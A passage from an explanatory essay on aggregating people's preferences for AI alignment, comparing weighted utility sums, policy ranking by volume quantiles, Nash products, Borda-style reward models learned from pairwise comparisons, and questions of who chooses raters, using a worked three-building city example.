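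Harsanyi's theorem does not supply the weights. A utility function has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, as a temperature scale does, so person 1's numbers still describe the same preferences if all of them are doubled. In the city example, doubling them produces the same totals as giving person 1 a weight of 2, so the opera house wins. So "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone has chosen the units.

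Doubling person 1's dollar figures has the same effect on the choice of building as doubling their weight, but the payments differ. Person 1 pays 9 for the opera house if they double their figures, and 4.5 if they have a weight of 2 instead.

The same freedom weakens a familiar objection to adding utilities, the "utility monster" who gets far more utility from resources than anyone else and so receives everything. The essay's reply is to multiply the monster's utility by a small number. That removes the problem, but the theorem does not determine how small the number should be.

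Harsanyi argued for equal weights with a thought experiment in which you choose for the city without knowing which of its three residents you will be, with an equal chance of being each. The opera house is then worth 2.33 on average, the school 3 and the park 3.33, so you would choose the park. John Rawls thought that people behind such a veil of ignorance should protect the worst-off (Moore, Choi and Levine, *Intuitions of Compromise*, 2024), which would lead them to choose the school. Both arguments assume that you can compare being person 1 with an opera house to being person 3 with a park, so neither provides the common unit.

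Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some comparisons between people are possible. If one person avoids the inconvenience of wearing a mask and another falls severely ill as a result, the illness should count for more. They argue that such judgments need a moral justification that utility theory cannot provide. They also doubt the theorem's first condition, because people may be unable to rank some options and would then have no utility function to include in the sum.

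A defender of weighted sums can accept most of this and still argue that the planner needs only a rough scale for three buildings, not one for everything people value. Even if she refuses to compare people, she has to pick a building, and any choice favours someone. If she uses weights, others can at least see the judgment she made.

### Dollars and wealth

Mechanism design usually takes money as the common unit. This makes reports easy to interpret, but it gives richer people more influence, because they will pay more for the same benefit.

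Suppose person 3 is rich, so an extra thousand dollars does them half as much good as it does the others. In units of well-being, person 3's values for the three buildings are then 0.5, 1 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 6. The totals become 6.5, 8 and 7, so the school wins. If the city adds up dollars instead, it builds the park, but only because person 3 is rich.

Weights can correct this. Giving person 3 a weight of ½ produces the same totals, and reporting honestly is still everyone's best strategy. It also raises person 3's price for the park from 3 to 6, while the school stays free, so person 3 now does better with the school.

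To make this correction, the planner has to learn what a dollar means to each person from something other than their reports. Person 3's figures could equally come from a poor resident who badly needs the park, and if the planner asked people how rich they were, everyone would have a reason to claim poverty. Using a single weight per person also assumes that someone's second thousand dollars matters as much to them as their first. And the correction doesn't help people who have no money to pay with, however much they care.

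The best argument for measuring values in plain dollars is that the winners could compensate the losers. Compared with the school, the park is worth $4,000 more to person 3, $2,000 less to person 1 and $1,000 less to person 2. If person 3 paid $2,500 to person 1 and $1,250 to person 2, all three would prefer the park, even though person 3 is rich. But weighted VCG payments do not provide this compensation.

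When nobody pays, there is no market price to set the unit, so designers often rescale each person's values to run from 0 to 1. Person 1's values become 1, 0.33 and 0, person 2's become 0, 1 and 0.8, and person 3's become 0, 0.2 and 1. The park wins with a total of 1.8, against 1.53 for the school. Rescaling amounts to dividing each person's values by that person's range, so the weights depend on the reports and the rule is no longer a neutral affine maximizer. It also makes a mild preference count as much as a strong one.

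### Ranking policies instead of adding rewards

The most developed rival approach in AI avoids the question of units. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, consider a system that moves between states and chooses an action in each. Every participant has a reward for each state-action pair and values a policy by the average reward it yields over time.

Researchers can estimate such rewards by watching what a person does. But someone whose rewards were all twice as large would behave in the same way, so behaviour cannot reveal the unit, and the sum of the estimated rewards depends on an accident of scale. Alamdari and colleagues therefore ask how highly each participant ranks a policy. There are infinitely many policies, so they measure rank by volume:

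1. They represent each policy as a point, which records how often the system takes each action in each state. Together, the points form a convex shape with flat sides.
2. A participant's value for a policy is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a flat cut through the shape separates the policies the participant likes less from those they like more.
3. The policy's score for that participant is the fraction of the shape's volume on the worse side of the cut.

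In the city, the policies are lotteries over the three buildings, and together they form a triangle. Person 1 prefers an equal lottery to 54 per cent of all lotteries, person 2 to 45 per cent and person 3 to 55 per cent. Doubling anyone's numbers leaves these scores unchanged.

Alamdari and colleagues adapt several voting rules to such scores. Their *max-quantile* rule picks the policy whose lowest score is highest. Under this rule, the city would hold a lottery with chances of about 30 per cent for the opera house, 40 for the school and 30 for the park. Each resident prefers this lottery to just over half of all lotteries. Their version of the *Borda count* adds up the scores and gives the school a 30 per cent chance and the park 70, so person 1 again gets very little. *Approval* counts the participants whose score reaches a threshold such as 0.9. The *proportional veto core* lets any share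 of the participants veto the same share of the policies, so 60 per cent of them can block a policy if they all prefer slightly more than 40 per cent of the other policies to it.

The main guarantee is that some policy always gets a score of at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, from everyone. The policy at the shape's centre of mass achieves this, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least that fraction of the volume on each side. No higher score can be guaranteed in general. Maximizing a weighted sum doesn't guarantee any such minimum. With equal weights, for example, the city builds the park with certainty, which scores 0 for person 1.

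Finding the policy that is the outright favourite of the most participants is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. The approval rule with a threshold above 7/8 is also NP-hard. The max-quantile rule is easier to compute, once one can estimate volumes.

In the experiments, a system monitored five warehouses and could inspect one at a time. Each participant cared about incidents at some of the warehouses, and a random multiplier set the scale of their rewards. The table gives averages over ten random instances, with each participant's result rescaled to between 0 and 1. The Gini index measures inequality, with 0 meaning perfect equality. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the participants' results, so higher is better.

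| Rule | Gini, 5 participants | Nash welfare, 5 participants | Gini, 10 participants | Nash welfare, 10 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Worst-off first | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The sum did badly because one participant had almost no influence on it. This is a fair warning against adding rewards whose units are meaningless, but weaker evidence against weighted sums in general. The experiment drew the units at random, which made them meaningless, and then judged the results by measures that don't depend on units. If the multipliers had reflected how much people stood to lose, it would have been right to favour those with large ones. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative, a sum of the rescaled rewards, which the random multipliers would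 not have affected either.

Ranking gives a participant who hardly cares as much influence as one whose livelihood depends on the result. As far as anyone knows, ranking rules are also not strategyproof. Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that no reasonable rule of this kind can be, though they expect manipulation to be difficult when the system infers rewards from behaviour, because a participant would have to act out a false preference.

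Each rule took under ten minutes for 243 states and ten participants, after up to two hours of sampling random policies. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of states will need better algorithms. A language model has far more states than that, because its state is all the text so far. Procaccia has since co-written a survey of social choice for language models, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), which deals mainly with rules that learn from comparisons between replies.

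### Products and minimums

If the planner has values on a common scale, she can still combine them in other ways. The *Nash product* multiplies them together, while maximin ranks options by their lowest value.

| Goal | A (opera house) | B (school) | C (park) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 7 | 9 | 10 | C |
| Sum, weights 1, 1, ½ | 6.5 | 8 | 7 | B |
| Nash product | 0 | 20 | 0 | B |
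| Lowest value | 0 | 2 | 0 | B |

Weights of 1, 1 and ½ agree with the Nash product here, but no fixed weights agree with it in every case. Suppose the residents exchange their valuations in all six possible ways. The products stay at 0, 20 and 0, so the school always has the highest product. For any fixed weights, a building's weighted total, averaged over the six arrangements, is its plain total times the average weight. The park's plain total is 10 and the school's is 9, so the park must be ahead of the school in at least one arrangement. With weights of 1, 1 and ½, this happens when persons 1 and 3 exchange valuations, and the park then beats the school by 10 to 8.

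The Nash product does not need a common unit, because doubling person 1's numbers doubles every product and leaves the winner unchanged. But it needs a meaningful zero, usually what each person would get if the group failed to agree. If person 1 adds 5 to each value, the products become 0, 70 and 120, and the park wins. As with maximin, this means no payments can make the Nash product truthful.

Multiplying people's values also gives a veto to anyone who gets nothing. If the park were worth 600 to person 3 instead of 6, its product would still be 0, because someone else gets nothing from it, and the city would still build the school. A weighted sum would let person 3's large gain outweigh the others' small losses, and many people would think that right if the gain were a cure for an illness.

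Moore and colleagues tested which approach people prefer. They told US adults recruited online that a health department was considering three proposals, each affecting three equal-sized groups. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper visits. In one choice, one proposal saved two groups $101 per visit and the third group $1, while another saved every group $51. The first has the higher sum, 203 against 153, but the second has a much higher product.

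Participants were asked which proposal was the best compromise. Where the sum and the product gave different results, 145 to 165 of 216 answers favoured the product and 24 to 38 favoured the sum when participants saw a chart. Without a chart, 116 favoured the product and 37 the sum. Random guessing would have given each about 72. Participants also preferred the product to maximin and to a sum with a penalty for inequality.

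The preference is clear, but the word "compromise" may have encouraged it, since it suggests something that every group could accept. The answers given without charts are also less reliable. When the sum and the product agreed, only 56 of 132 such answers matched them, so some participants probably struggled with the numbers.

A deeper problem with treating the result as evidence against addition is that multiplying values gives the same choice as adding their logarithms, which grow more and more slowly. A participant who thought that the first $50 off a medical bill matters more than the next $50 would therefore choose the even proposal while adding up well-being. The essay on Harsanyi's theorem similarly warns that intuitions about sharing good things may not carry over to sharing utility. The study shows that people dislike adding dollars and days, but it can't show that they would dislike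 adding well-being, because the proposals didn't give amounts of well-being.

The two rules often agree. They disagreed in 17 per cent of cases when Moore and colleagues drew benefits at random between 1 and 101, and in 89 of 12,600 cases in data from Moral Machine.

### Rules learned from comparisons

Developers of language models usually have only people's choices between pairs of replies, not valuations they could add or multiply. Halpern and colleagues explain that a reward model trained on plenty of these choices, and able to give any reply any score, ranks the replies by their Borda scores. A reply's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another reply chosen at random. So this kind of training does not maximize a weighted sum of people's values.

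In the city, an ordinary Borda count gives a building one point each time a resident ranks it above another building. The opera house gets 2 points, the school 4 and the park 3, so the school wins. If the planner adds two slightly smaller versions of the park, which everyone ranks just below the original, the school's score rises to 8 and the original park's to 9. The park now wins, although nobody's opinion of the school or the park has changed.

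This matters for language models because they often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbors, but someone has to define when two replies are close. A neutral affine maximizer doesn't need such a remedy because each alternative's total depends only on the values assigned to that alternative. The park stays at 10 and the school at 9 however many similar parks are on the list.

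Real reward models have to score replies that nobody has judged, so they can't set each reply's score freely. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that, because of this constraint, standard training can violate unanimity by producing a model that ranks one reply above another even though everyone prefers the second. The paper also presents rules that avoid such failures.

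Hollender and Kraiczy's *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) explains the failure with a one-person example. Suppose the person cares more about warmth than accuracy. Reply a is far more accurate than reply b. Reply c is slightly warmer than b and less accurate by the same amount, so the person prefers c to b. If the size of the reward model's weights is capped, training puts almost all the weight on accuracy, because accuracy separates a from the other two. The model then ranks b above c. When several people disagree, their conflicting choices limit the size of the weights in the same way, even without a fixed cap.

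Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail when the reward model is more flexible, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably limited parameters. This can happen with only three voters and two features. Better data can help, because a linear reward model respects unanimity if the compared replies differ in every direction equally often and by equal amounts, provided that at least two voters differ.

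Even then, the model may go against a consistent majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault. If two camps want different things, following the majority gives everything to a camp with 51 per cent and nothing to one with 49, when a mixture may be better.

A weighted sum of known values can't violate unanimity, because raising everyone's value always raises the total. But the values are hard to know. Halpern and colleagues show that choices between two replies reveal which one has the higher total value only if the chance of choosing a reply rises linearly with the strength of the preference. An evenly split vote, for example, may mean that nobody cares or that two camps care intensely.

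The loss can be large. Suppose each person's values for the replies lie between 0 and 1, and let η measure how reliably people choose the reply they like better. When η is large and each person makes one comparison, every rule has a worst case in which it achieves only about 2/η of the best possible average value. Ordinary reward learning can do at least twice as badly. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a lottery over replies that no other lottery beats in a vote, achieves the best possible guarantee. It is unrelated to the Nash product. The guarantee gets worse as people become more reliable, because perfectly reliable choices give no information about how much people care.

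Asking each person for slightly more information would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person reveal enough about the mix of preferences to maximize a sum, a Nash product or any other such goal. How long people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Who decides

A designer who uses a voting rule also has to make a moral choice. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that choosing the procedure, deciding who takes part and deciding how to measure what they want are all moral decisions.

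AI companies make many of these decisions when they recruit raters. Conitzer and colleagues note that raters often come from online marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. People who are affected by a model but never asked have a weight of zero, like a sink, but they don't receive the payments a sink does. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing from citizens' assemblies, which select members to represent a whole population, or letting people vote for representatives or delegate their say to others.

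Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to the sum because what people tell a developer may not be what the developer should add up. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that copies copyrighted stories, but that doesn't show that copying is right. If most raters don't notice some form of discrimination, an equal-weight average of their ratings won't reflect it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto and choosing raters from among the people a harm affects most.

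Weighted sums can accommodate much of this objection. Choosing raters who are directly affected means giving them more weight, and a developer can enforce a veto by removing replies from the list before anyone reports a value. The rest of the objection, that the numbers must measure the right thing, applies to every rule that uses numbers.

Two further objections concern scale. A single AI that maximized the satisfaction of all humanity would have to do an impossible calculation, and no company or government has an incentive to build one that served everyone impartially. These are strong objections to such a project, but they have little force when a company is choosing one of five models for its departments.

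Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose *contractualism* as an alternative. On this view, an AI system should follow standards that the people it affects have agreed on, or would agree on, for that system's role. They think people will agree on such standards more easily than on a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences. They argue that adding up preferences risks even more conflict than negotiation does, unless a few actors set the weights for everyone.

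The two ideas are compatible if the participants negotiate the weights. For a neutral affine maximizer, they would have to do so before they know the options. Once the three residents have seen their table, they are bargaining over what to build. If the others keep a weight of 1, person 1 will insist on a weight above 1.5, because that secures the opera house, and person 3 will refuse any weight below 0.75, because that would lose the park.
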